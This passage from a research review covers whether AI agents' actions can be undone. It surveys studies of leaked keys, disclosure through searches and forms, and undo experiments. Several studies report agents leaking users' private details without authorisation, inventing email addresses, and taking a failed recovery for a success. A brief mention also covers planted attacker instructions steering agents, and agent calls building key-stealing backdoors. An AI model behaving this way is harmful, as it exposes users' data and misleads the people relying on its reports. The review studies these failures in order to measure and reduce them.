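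No outsider accessed the keys that were public for only 60 seconds, so a very quick correction can work. The automatic safeguard, in which GitHub reported the keys to AWS and AWS restricted them, took effect 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Replacing a key is usually quick, but many owners never do it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, has retested a set of keys that worked in 2022. According to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

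Truffle Security, another vendor, retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys in August 2026 and found that 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because AWS had already restricted some of these keys and many gave access to abandoned experiments. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median bill for July was three cents. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account.

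In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested what owners do when warned that their keys are exposed. They scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys, which had been exposed for 12 months on average. They then emailed the owners and checked the sites and keys every day.

| | Before the warning | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
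| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

In the first two weeks, owners removed half of the exposures but disabled only 26% of the keys. Removal alone is a weak remedy because caches and archives keep copies of the page. Exposures later rose because developers published the same keys again, probably by accident.

Disabling a key doesn't take back information that someone has already read with it. One key in the study gave access to a statewide school safety system that held threat assessments of pupils. The owner disabled the key, but anyone who had copied an assessment would still have it.

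### What recall, takedown and the courts can reach

Message recall works best before the message goes out. Gmail's "undo send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds, so a cancelled message never reaches anyone. Outlook can recall a delivered message, but only from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation, so it can't retrieve the wrong tax file sent to an outside client. Zhang and colleagues point out that even where recall works, people can't "unsee" sensitive information. A designer could give an agent's email tool a much longer delay than Gmail's, since few routine messages need to go out within a minute.

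**Revoking a link** is more useful. If the assistant had sent a link to the file instead of attaching it, the firm could have switched the link off and checked the access log. If nobody had opened the link, this would have undone the mistake completely. The log can show that a link was opened when no person opened it, because security software often opens links automatically. Revoking the link doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

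**Takedown** removes a page from one site but leaves copies elsewhere. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-ons for agents, found that 107 projects had removed exposed keys after a warning, but the same keys remained in over 50 independent copies of the projects. Truffle Security had seen 43% of the keys it found in more than one place, and its largest single source of keys was a site that hosts datasets for training AI models.

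Taking down leaked credentials can also distract from the more important repair, revoking them. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public GitHub project for almost six months. The project was already offline when KrebsOnSecurity published its first report on May 18. But the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours after the takedown, as Apostol reported in *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys in Public GitHub Repository, Report Says*.

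**Search delisting** makes a page harder to find. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, people have been able to ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their name, such as pages with outdated information. The page stays online, and other search terms may still lead to it. In 2019 the court ruled that EU law does not require Google to delist results worldwide.

**The right to erasure**, in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data in certain cases. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person has asked for its deletion. Exceptions include free expression and legal claims. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal use, so it may not cover a client who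 keeps the tax file out of curiosity. It also doesn't protect a company's secret plans, because they aren't personal data.

**Confidentiality orders** can forbid people to use or pass on what they know, provided a court can identify and reach them. In 1988 Britain's highest court refused to stop newspapers from reporting a former intelligence officer's memoirs, because the book was already on sale abroad. But in 2016 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ban on naming a celebrity in a story about their sex life, although foreign media had already published the name, because new coverage would intrude further on the celebrity's privacy. An order can therefore limit the harm from a private fact even after it has been published, but it does much less to protect a business plan that competitors have read.

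### Disclosure through reading

The assistant can also disclose information without sending a message. If it searches the web for a client's name and "insolvency lawyer", the search company learns that someone is connecting the two. If it requests a web address that contains the client's tax number, the site may log the number even if the page doesn't exist. A translation service receives all the text it translates. MCP's read-only hint can accurately describe a tool that does any of these things, because the tool modifies nothing.

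An agent's web searches can together reveal a secret even if each one looks harmless. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined a fictional company's private documents with public web pages. A second language model saw only the agent's web searches, in order, and tried to work out private facts. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in a grocer's online traffic, then searches for something else that was at 15%. Someone who sees these searches can infer that the traffic grew by 15%.

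With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, the observer got at least part of a private fact right in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to solve more tasks raised this to 51.8%, partly because the agent learned to search more. Training that also penalised leaks cut the rate to 6.5%, and the agent solved 58.1% of the tasks, up from 48.7% before training. This agent searched more often than the original but named the company in far fewer of its queries.

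The amount of information the searches disclosed also depended on which model was reading them. On 100 of the tasks, the original agent's leak rate was 38.3% with the usual observer and 52.0% with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model. Opus also did the scoring, so part of the difference may come from more lenient scoring. Still, a search company that keeps its logs can analyse them again later with a better model, which may infer information from queries that reveal nothing today.

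An agent can also disclose secrets to the company that runs its language model. In the study of agent skills, 75.8% of the 520 add-ons that leaked credentials did so by printing them in output that went into the model's input.

### Deliberate messages and incidental notifications

Waghmare and Sufi's rule treats any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible. This suits a gate, because the decision to send comes before anyone knows whether the recipient will read, copy or ignore the message. But the rule puts confirming a lunch in the same class as revealing a diagnosis. A firm that doesn't want to approve every lunch confirmation also has to consider the stakes, for instance by authorising routine messages to known clients in advance.

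A change that automatically notifies people is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant renames a shared document to "Redundancies, March", and the software emails the new title to everyone who follows the document, including an outside consultant. Waghmare and Sufi would classify this as a renaming, which is easy to undo, while a reviewer who took every notification into account would choose a higher class.

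Ignoring notifications would miss the disclosure of the redundancies, while counting every notification would classify fixing a typo as irreversible if the document had one outside follower. A better test is whether the notification tells an outsider something they could not already see. A notification containing the new title does, but "this document has changed" usually doesn't. To apply the test, a designer has to know what each notification contains, which the tool's description may not mention.

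Waghmare and Sufi classify fetching a web page as having no effect, but their software can raise the rating to R4 if the agent has already read data in the same session.

### How often agents reveal too much

*ToolMinimize* (2026) tested two older models on 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as a request to check the weather near a doctor's office. GPT-4o included at least one unnecessary personal detail in 81.5% of its tool calls, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 87.5%.

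In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents reveal through clicks as well as text. They gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, each with background that the purchase didn't require, such as a recent divorce. An agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product for divorce parties. In one setup on Amazon, GPT-4o revealed such details outright 905 times through clicks and other navigation, and 182 times through typed text.

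Roh and colleagues conclude that behaviour reveals about five times as much as text, but not all of their results show this. With the same setup on eBay, the counts were 28 for behaviour and 58 for text. If details that the site could infer are included, the Amazon totals are 950 and 507, a ratio of less than two. A filter that checked only typed text would still have missed most of the disclosures on Amazon.

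Forms put more pressure on an agent to disclose information, because an empty field can stop it from finishing. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. In the main test, the user's summary lacked one required item, but the agent could access more sensitive records. The website also suggested that extra information would help. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37% across three agent programs and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

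The website's wording had a large effect even when nothing was missing. In the product returns, Cheong and colleagues scored disclosure from 0 to 100 by how many kinds of sensitive information the agent submitted and how sensitive they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.6 on a neutral site and 91.9 on the coaxing one, and GPT 5.4 scored 0 and 85.8. Both also disclosed details of other people, such as household members, who had no part in the return. Each of these scores comes from only ten runs. Two Gemini models disclosed nothing on either site.

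The measure also counts every optional field an agent fills in as unauthorised, so an agent that enters a relative as a contact on a medical form scores badly for something many patients would do themselves.

Some agents avoided disclosure by making things up. When a job application lacked the applicant's email address, three of the six models invented one in every run. They revealed nothing beyond the summary, but an employer would have had no way to reply.

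Some evidence also comes from real use. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examined 44,588 posts by 10,659 agents and describes three that revealed highly personal circumstances absent from their owners' visible Twitter histories.

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to be discreet. Three of the studies tried this, each with its own measure of disclosure:

| Study and model | No instruction | Privacy instruction |
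|---|---|---|
| *ToolMinimize*, GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| *ToolMinimize*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Gurung and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Roh and colleagues, GPT-4o | 58.9% | 86.0% |

The increase in the last row comes from only 13 shoppers, so it may be due to chance, but none of the instructions brought disclosure near zero. Cheong and colleagues also tried stricter wording that listed which sources the agent could open and which fields it could fill in. Agents then completed only 30% of the tasks, and they still disclosed something in 77% of those.

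Taking the decision away from the agent worked better. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant details from the request beforehand, the agents had less to reveal, and in most settings they completed at least as many tasks as before. Cheong and colleagues instead checked each field just before the form was sent and deleted unauthorised content, which stopped over 96% of the disclosures without further reducing task success. This check needs a list of the information each task requires. The researchers could write this list in advance for four kinds of form, but an agent on the open web will meet forms that no list covers.

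## Experiments on whether undo restores the earlier state

Changes to the firm's own files and databases look much easier to undo than a disclosure, because the software usually has an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such commands by having a tool make a change, running an undo procedure, and comparing the result with the state recorded beforehand. Because they used local test data, no outsider could see the change and the test program had the authority to reverse it, so two of the conditions for exact restoration were met by design.

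### Restoring a file that a colleague has since edited

Suppose the office assistant wrongly changes the fee in the second paragraph of a letter, and a partner later corrects a deadline in the fifth. The experiment compared three ways to undo the assistant's edit:

- **Whole-file snapshot.** The software puts back a copy saved before the edit, whatever has happened since.
- **Unchanged-only restore.** The software puts the copy back only if the file is exactly as the assistant left it. Otherwise it defers, which means that it leaves the file alone for a person to sort out.
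- **Three-way merge.** The software compares the saved copy, the assistant's version and the current version to work out who changed what. If the changes are in different places, it removes only the assistant's. If they overlap, it defers.

| After the agent's edit | Whole-file snapshot | Unchanged-only restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
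| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Defers | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Defers | Defers |

In a fourth scenario, the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. Waghmare and Sufi ran every combination on four test files that differed only in their characters and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. Each combination gave the same result on all four files, so the experiment produced only about ten distinct results.

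Restoring the snapshot would bring back the wrong deadline along with the right fee. A check that only compared the letter with the original would show a perfect restoration.

Some coding agents already offer this kind of undo. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a command that restores a changed file to its backed-up content. If someone has edited the file since the agent changed it, the command will erase their edits unless the software checks for them first.

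### Undoing changes in Git and in a database

The next experiment used three MCP tools for Git, which keeps the history of a project's files, and three for SQLite, a small database program. Waghmare and Sufi tried 16 scenarios with two sets of test text each, then repeated all 32 observations from scratch and got identical results. They compared the contents of the files and tables, what Git had selected for the next version, and what Git had recorded as the latest version and any unfinished merge, but ignored details such as timestamps. The two tools that only read data changed nothing.

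**Undoing a commit.** A Git commit records a new version of a project. The usual way to undo one, a "soft reset", makes Git treat the previous version as the latest, without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything the experiment measured.

Resetting the commit did not restore the earlier state when the commit had completed a merge, which joins two lines of work. While a merge is pending, Git keeps markers that identify the other line. The commit clears these markers, and the reset does not restore them. The files look right, but the next commit will be recorded as an ordinary change, with no link to the other line of work. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled the commit tool reversible, so this result counts against their label, at least for this way of undoing a commit.

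Resetting by one commit can also undo the wrong commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. A guard avoided this by checking first and deferring if the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

Before a commit, the user selects which changes to include, and one of the tools clears that selection. Selecting the file again restored the earlier selection if it had included all the changes in the file. If the user had selected only some of them, selecting the file again added the rest.

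**Creating a table.** The undo for a new database table is to delete ("drop") it. For a plain table, this restored the earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, which remained, empty, after the drop. This is probably harmless, but it makes the action compensable rather than exactly reversible. If somebody had added a row to the new table before the undo, dropping the table erased that row.

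SQLite's rollback command can't undo the tool's changes to a row, because rollback cancels only changes that are not yet final, and the tool makes its changes final before it reports back. A conditional reversal worked better. For example, after the agent changes a client's balance from $500 to $50, the reversal sets it back to $500 only if it is still $50. If a colleague has since changed it to $450, the command finds no match and does nothing. The reversal also preserved later changes to other rows.

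### Later work has to survive

Six of the 16 scenarios included later work by someone else. Of these, only the dropped-table scenario ended in exactly the starting state, and it did so because the undo deleted the other person's row. Four of the other five kept the later work, but in three of those the software had deferred instead of undoing the agent's change.

An undo has to remove the mistake and preserve the legitimate changes that people made afterwards. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on keeping versions of data, describes the goal as the state that would exist if the mistaken operation had never happened but all the later ones had. If *s* is the starting state, *a* the agent's change and *b* the later one, the undo should turn b[a[s]] into b[s]. Restoring a snapshot of *s* would also erase *b*.

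Sometimes b[s] makes no sense, because the later change depends on the mistake. For example, nobody could have added a row to a table the agent never created. If the partner's new fifth paragraph quotes a total based on the wrong fee, a three-way merge will correct the fee but leave the wrong total. Software can detect that two edits overlap, but often can't detect that one depends on the other, so a person may need to check even a successful merge.

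In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) used different software to test whether undo preserves later work. They studied agents that change their own settings, tools and files. In each of 300 tasks, an agent made one change, a second legitimate change followed, and the undo had to remove only the first.

| Undo method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
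| Snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of the affected part only | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Undo program written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot was bound to fail because it always erases the second change. The drop from 300 to 159 is more informative because those later changes involved a different item in the same part, such as another entry in the same list, and so did not directly conflict with the undo. Nearly half the attempts still failed, probably because restoring an old list also removes entries added since. A saved copy should therefore cover as little as possible beyond what the agent changed. The model-written programs never succeeded where the smaller snapshot failed.

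In a separate test, a model wrote 478 useful changes and an undo for each. When Sah and colleagues tried these from a range of starting states, 197 of the undos (41%) failed. When the model tried again with standard feedback on the failure, it fixed none of them. With more detailed feedback listing exactly what the undo had failed to restore, it fixed 38. With a larger set of undo commands to build from, but without the detailed feedback, it fixed 180. Better tools were also the most effective remedy for Zhai and colleagues' irreversible steps.

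### Closing a browser tab

An agent that tidies up after itself may close a tab containing someone's half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a test page, closed the tab, and tried several ways to get the text back, varying how the page stored it. The table shows the results for Chromium 158, Firefox 160 and Safari 18.5.

| How the page stored the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
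|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved for that tab only | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved in the browser after every edit | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Each result held for two drafts and a repeat of each. "Lost" means only that this route did not bring the text back.

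The experiment also included restarts of Chromium and Firefox. Only text that the page had saved in the browser came back after a restart with the same user profile, and nothing came back with a separate, empty profile. An agent that works in a temporary profile could therefore lose even an autosaved draft.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts closing a tab in class R3 regardless of the page. Their results range from full recovery to none, so no single class fits closing a tab. A designer could avoid the question by having the agent leave tabs open or copy any unsaved text before closing them.

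The difference between browsers may come partly from how the researchers ran them. They operated Safari through its ordinary menus but used automation software to run the other two without a visible window. A designer should test the browser and set-up that the agent will use.

### How often agents get back to an earlier state

None of these experiments measures how often undo succeeds in ordinary software. Waghmare and Sufi chose scenarios to test particular claims and used invented files and drafts. Their saved copies stayed intact, whereas real backups may have been deleted or may never have worked. The changes also happened one at a time. In a busy office, someone could save a file after the system checks that it is unchanged but before it restores the earlier version, and lose their work despite the check. Locking can prevent this. In *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a video editor that people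 share with agents, nobody else can edit or undo while an agent's run has the sole right to save changes.

There is little data on how often agents' own rollbacks restore the earlier state, partly because few agents can roll anything back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, lists rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects as even rarer.

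In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents that click and type on a desktop computer recover from mistakes. After an agent completed a task, they returned it to a point partway through, had the same model make a deliberate mistake, and let the agent continue. They counted a recovery only if the screen matched the earlier one almost exactly and replaying the remaining steps of the original run then completed the task. The second requirement catches damage that doesn't show on the screen, such as a changed settings file.

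| Agent, not told to go back | Recovered, up to 2 steps allowed | Recovered, up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The top three agents did worse with more steps, probably because agents that aren't told to go back carry on with their task. The low figures therefore partly reflect what agents tend to do, not only what they can do. When Bang and colleagues told the agents to return to the earlier state and showed them a picture of it, the recovery rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. Newer models have since replaced the two strongest in the table.

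An agent can also mistake a failed recovery for a successful one. In one run, a terminal window covered the screen after the recovery attempt, but the agent continued as if the font menu were still open. The tests involved no second person, so they do not show whether an agent's recovery would preserve that person's later changes.

Bookings may be harder to undo than clicks. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to book flights for three people and made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. A plain agent failed in all three attempts, even with written advice on recovery. RAC, which logs every call and uses ordinary software to run the cancellations in reverse order, succeeded in two of three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods.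 When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it could treat a sent email as harmless.

Before undoing an action, an agent has to know whether it happened. A payment can go through while the confirmation gets lost, so an agent that receives no confirmation can't tell whether it paid. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that if the agent then issues a refund, it may be refunding a payment that never took place. If it retries instead, it may pay twice.

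*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which a change took effect but its confirmation was removed. Two small models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. On the tasks they could do, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation was missing. With simple retries, 53.3% of all trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Two newer models succeeded 21.5% of the time with simple retries and 97.2% of the time when every service recognised and ignored repeated requests.

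Changes that stopped partway were the hardest to repair. On four such tasks, three of the four recovery methods never succeeded. The fourth, which checked the current state before retrying, succeeded in 25.9% of trials, but all its successes came from one task where the agent could see how much of the change had gone through. Sah and colleagues did not test what happens when the undo itself stops partway.

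## Counts of tool labels and of deployed agents' actions

Studies larger than the recovery experiments have tried to measure how common hard-to-undo actions are, some by counting the tools available to agents and others by counting the calls agents made. Counting tools gives an unused email tool the same weight as a search tool that agents call a million times a day.

### What servers declare about their tools

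Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of MCP's official registry on July 27, 2026 and asked each of its 9,234 remotely hosted servers for a list of tools. Just over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. The researchers read the four hints on every tool but did not call any tools.

One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one, so some results change a great deal when its tools are excluded.

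| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No hints at all | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints filled in | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive hint filled in on a read-only tool | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive hint filled in where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Servers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of all tools, but the hint is meaningless for most of them because they are also labelled read-only.

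A publisher can also fill in hints from a template. The most common combination (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher is excluded. Those labels may well be accurate, but they are weak evidence that anyone considered each tool separately.

MCP treats a tool as destructive by default, so declaring it destructive has the same effect as leaving the hint out. Only an explicit "false" on a tool that can make changes gives the client new information, and servers supplied that for about 9.8% of tools. The default also raises the share of tools that a client has to treat as destructive from 3.1% to at least 29%, because it covers tools with no hints.

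The census left out servers that users install on their own computers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of these at random and tried to start each one once. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none, so a missing hint in this sample reflects the developer's habits rather than the particular tool. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had no hints, so studies of well-known servers alone will probably overstate how complete labelling is.

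### What reviewers judge the tools to do

Someone has to examine the code to find destructive tools that servers have not labelled. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine the code of 1,519 tools in 40 repositories. After resolving disagreements between the models, they counted 319 tools (21%) as destructive. At least 193 of these had neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step on the server.

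Missing labels are clearly common, but the 21% and the 3.1% can't show exactly how common. They don't establish that servers fail to declare six out of seven destructive tools, because the two studies sampled different servers, and Yao and colleagues also counted tools that send messages or move money, which MCP's narrower definition of "destructive" need not cover. The models also classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

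Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to classify 536 tools from 20 servers by how recoverable their effects are. In their registry, 62.1% of tools have no effect and 21.5% are irreversible. They also translated the tools' MCP hints into classes and compared these with the registry for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify.

| Registry class | Tools in the registry | Tools compared | Hints gave the same class |
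|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 303 | 280 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 28 | 7 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 39 | 3 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 98 | 73 |

The classes differed for 118 tools. The hints gave a higher class than the registry for 85 of them and a lower class for 33. Almost all the matches were at the two ends of the scale, and only 10 of the 80 tools in the middle three classes matched.

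The 118 differences don't give an error rate, because neither the registry nor MCP's hints provide a correct answer to compare with. The registry's classes are draft judgments, and the experiment with Git merges found an exception to one of them. MCP's hints describe something other than recovery. The count also depends on the rule for translating hints into classes, which puts every open-world tool that isn't read-only in R4. Of the 85 tools that got a higher class from the hints than from the registry, 81 ended up in R4.

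Many of the differences would not affect a gate either. If the gate requires approval from R2 upwards, 57 of the 118 tools get the same response from both sources. Of the other 61, 20 would run without approval under the hints but need it under the registry, and the reverse is true of 41. Ten of those 20 are marked read-only in the hints but irreversible in the registry. A designer should check these first, because a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run them without it.

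### What deployed agents do

A count of tools can give a poor picture of which ones people install. Downloads give a rough idea of which ones they use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, had a language model classify 177,436 public tools. Tools that directly change something outside the agent made up 36.0% of the tools but 64.8% of downloads. Official servers from companies such as PayPal and Google supplied under 5% of the tools but well over half of the downloads.

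Download counts still don't measure how often agents call tools, because a developer may install a package once and use it thousands of times, or never. Each download also includes every tool in the package, even if the agent needs only one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to assess 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the traffic of customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way.

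Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent was acting. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant it could do substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
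| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The risk scores do not measure reversibility. Retrieving a medical record changes nothing in the database, yet it scored twice as high as trading cryptocurrency, where the agent may be unable to reverse a payment. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions. It could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

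The 0.8% figure is also sensitive to small errors in Claude's labels. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the calls it labelled irreversible would actually be reversible. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other errors, the true share would be 1.6%.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. In manual checks, Claude sometimes identified a human where none was involved, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a designer might want their involvement most.

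The most useful figure for gates would be the share of calls that were irreversible and had no human involved, but the published totals don't determine it. If humans were involved in irreversible calls as often as in others, the share would be about 0.2%, or roughly 2,000 calls in the sample. It could be close to zero if humans were involved in nearly every irreversible call, or as high as 0.8% if they were involved in none.

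The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Agents that do more office work or handle more payments could have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

### From tools to calls to tasks

The figures of 21.5% for irreversible tools and 0.8% for irreversible calls can both be correct, even for the same agent. Suppose the accountancy firm's assistant has ten tools, two of which are irreversible. It handles each client query with 124 calls that read files or make reversible edits, then sends one email, which is irreversible. Then 20% of its tools and 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every query involves an irreversible action.

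The share also depends on the tasks and on which actions are counted. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that 22% of tool calls had external effects. That category includes creating and updating records, which agents can often undo. The benchmark tasks are also mostly jobs such as customer service, where the agent often has to change something. The 22% therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.8%.

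A firm deciding how often its staff will have to approve something may care more about tasks than calls. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task with *n* calls includes at least one irreversible call is

1 − 0.992ⁿ

The table applies this to three task lengths. The recorded benchmark runs that Waghmare and Sufi studied averaged about 6 calls. Claude Code sessions at workshops for scientific data curators averaged about 38, according to *Agents for Everyone* (2026). The 200-call task is a hypothetical long job.

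| Calls per task | Tasks with an irreversible call, if calls are independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 5% |
| 38 | 26% | 30% |
| 200 | 80% | 100% |

The last column does not assume independence. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, tasks with 38 calls contain 0.30 irreversible calls on average, so at most 30% of these tasks can contain any. The lowest possible share is 0.8% at every length, which would require every task with an irreversible call to consist entirely of irreversible calls. For long tasks, then, the per-call figure alone is almost no guide to how many tasks include an irreversible action.

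Independence is unrealistic because the task largely determines what the agent does. For example, a request to invite clients to a meeting will nearly always end in a message, while a request to summarise a file rarely will. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that external effects were usually few and came late in a run. Separate runs of the same task also produced the same external effects far more often than chance would predict. When an attacker planted the same instruction in different runs, an average of 84% of those runs produced the same external effect.

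The formula can be very misleading. Suppose a firm's agents carry out 40 office tasks of 20 calls each and 60 coding tasks of 70 calls each. Every office task ends with one email, and these emails are the only irreversible calls. That makes 40 irreversible calls out of 5,000, or 0.8%. The formula predicts an irreversible call in 15% of the office tasks and 43% of the coding tasks, but the true figures are 100% and 0%.

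Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, so a coding job with 500 file edits had 100 times the weight of an office job with five calls. If long coding jobs contain fewer irreversible calls per hundred than short office jobs, the 0.8% figure understates the rate for office work.

To find the true share of tasks, researchers would need a random sample of complete tasks. They would have to classify each call using its arguments and circumstances, such as whether a backup existed or who received an email, and record whether a person approved that call. Anthropic cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions. It can for Claude Code, and a later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but those sessions come from one product used mostly for programming.

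A company that runs its own agents can do the count on a much smaller scale, because it can log every call and knows which ones were tests. A random sample of 400 tasks would estimate the share with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, provided the company classified the calls correctly.

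## Tests of how well people and models judge an action's class

To count or gate irreversible actions, a person or system must be able to recognise them. Researchers have tested this ability by checking whether two people give the same action the same label, comparing models' answers with people's, and observing what models do when they have to act.

### Where trained people disagree

Zhang and colleagues trained 16 annotators to label actions in phone apps, such as sending a message or changing a password. Two annotators looked at screenshots and a description of each action, and a third settled any disagreement. For reversibility, they chose among five categories:

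- Instantly reversible, such as switching dark mode on or off.
- Reversible in several steps, such as restoring a deleted account after confirming ownership.
- Reversible in several steps within a time limit, such as retracting a message.
- Different at different stages, such as cancelling an order.
- Irreversible without outside help, such as deleting an account that only customer service can restore.

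The first two annotators chose the same category for only 55.5% of actions, but they agreed on overall impact 95.0% of the time. They rated impact as minimal if they would let an agent act without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would insist on taking the action themselves.

The reversibility categories overlap, which probably explains part of the difference. Cancelling an order, for example, involves stages, a time limit and perhaps several steps. The screenshots may also not show the fact that decides the category. Two of the examples above concern a deleted account, whose category depends only on the company's recovery policy. The annotators only had to know their own wishes to rate impact. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of which actions people want to approve, but weak evidence of which they can undo.

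Both percentages include matches by chance. These are more likely with three options than with five, and more likely when most actions are harmless. The annotators also labelled tasks from two older collections, and rated fewer than 8% of them as having more than minimal impact. If the 95.0% includes these tasks, much of the agreement is about harmless browsing.

In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students read 156 short scenarios and decided whether an agent should carry out a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on the choice among all four responses. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on seven.

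Waghmare and Sufi had a reviewer assess 150 tools from their registry, including every tool listed as restorable or compensable. The reviewer rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence.

| Class | Tools in the registry sample | Reviewer's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 26 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 65 |

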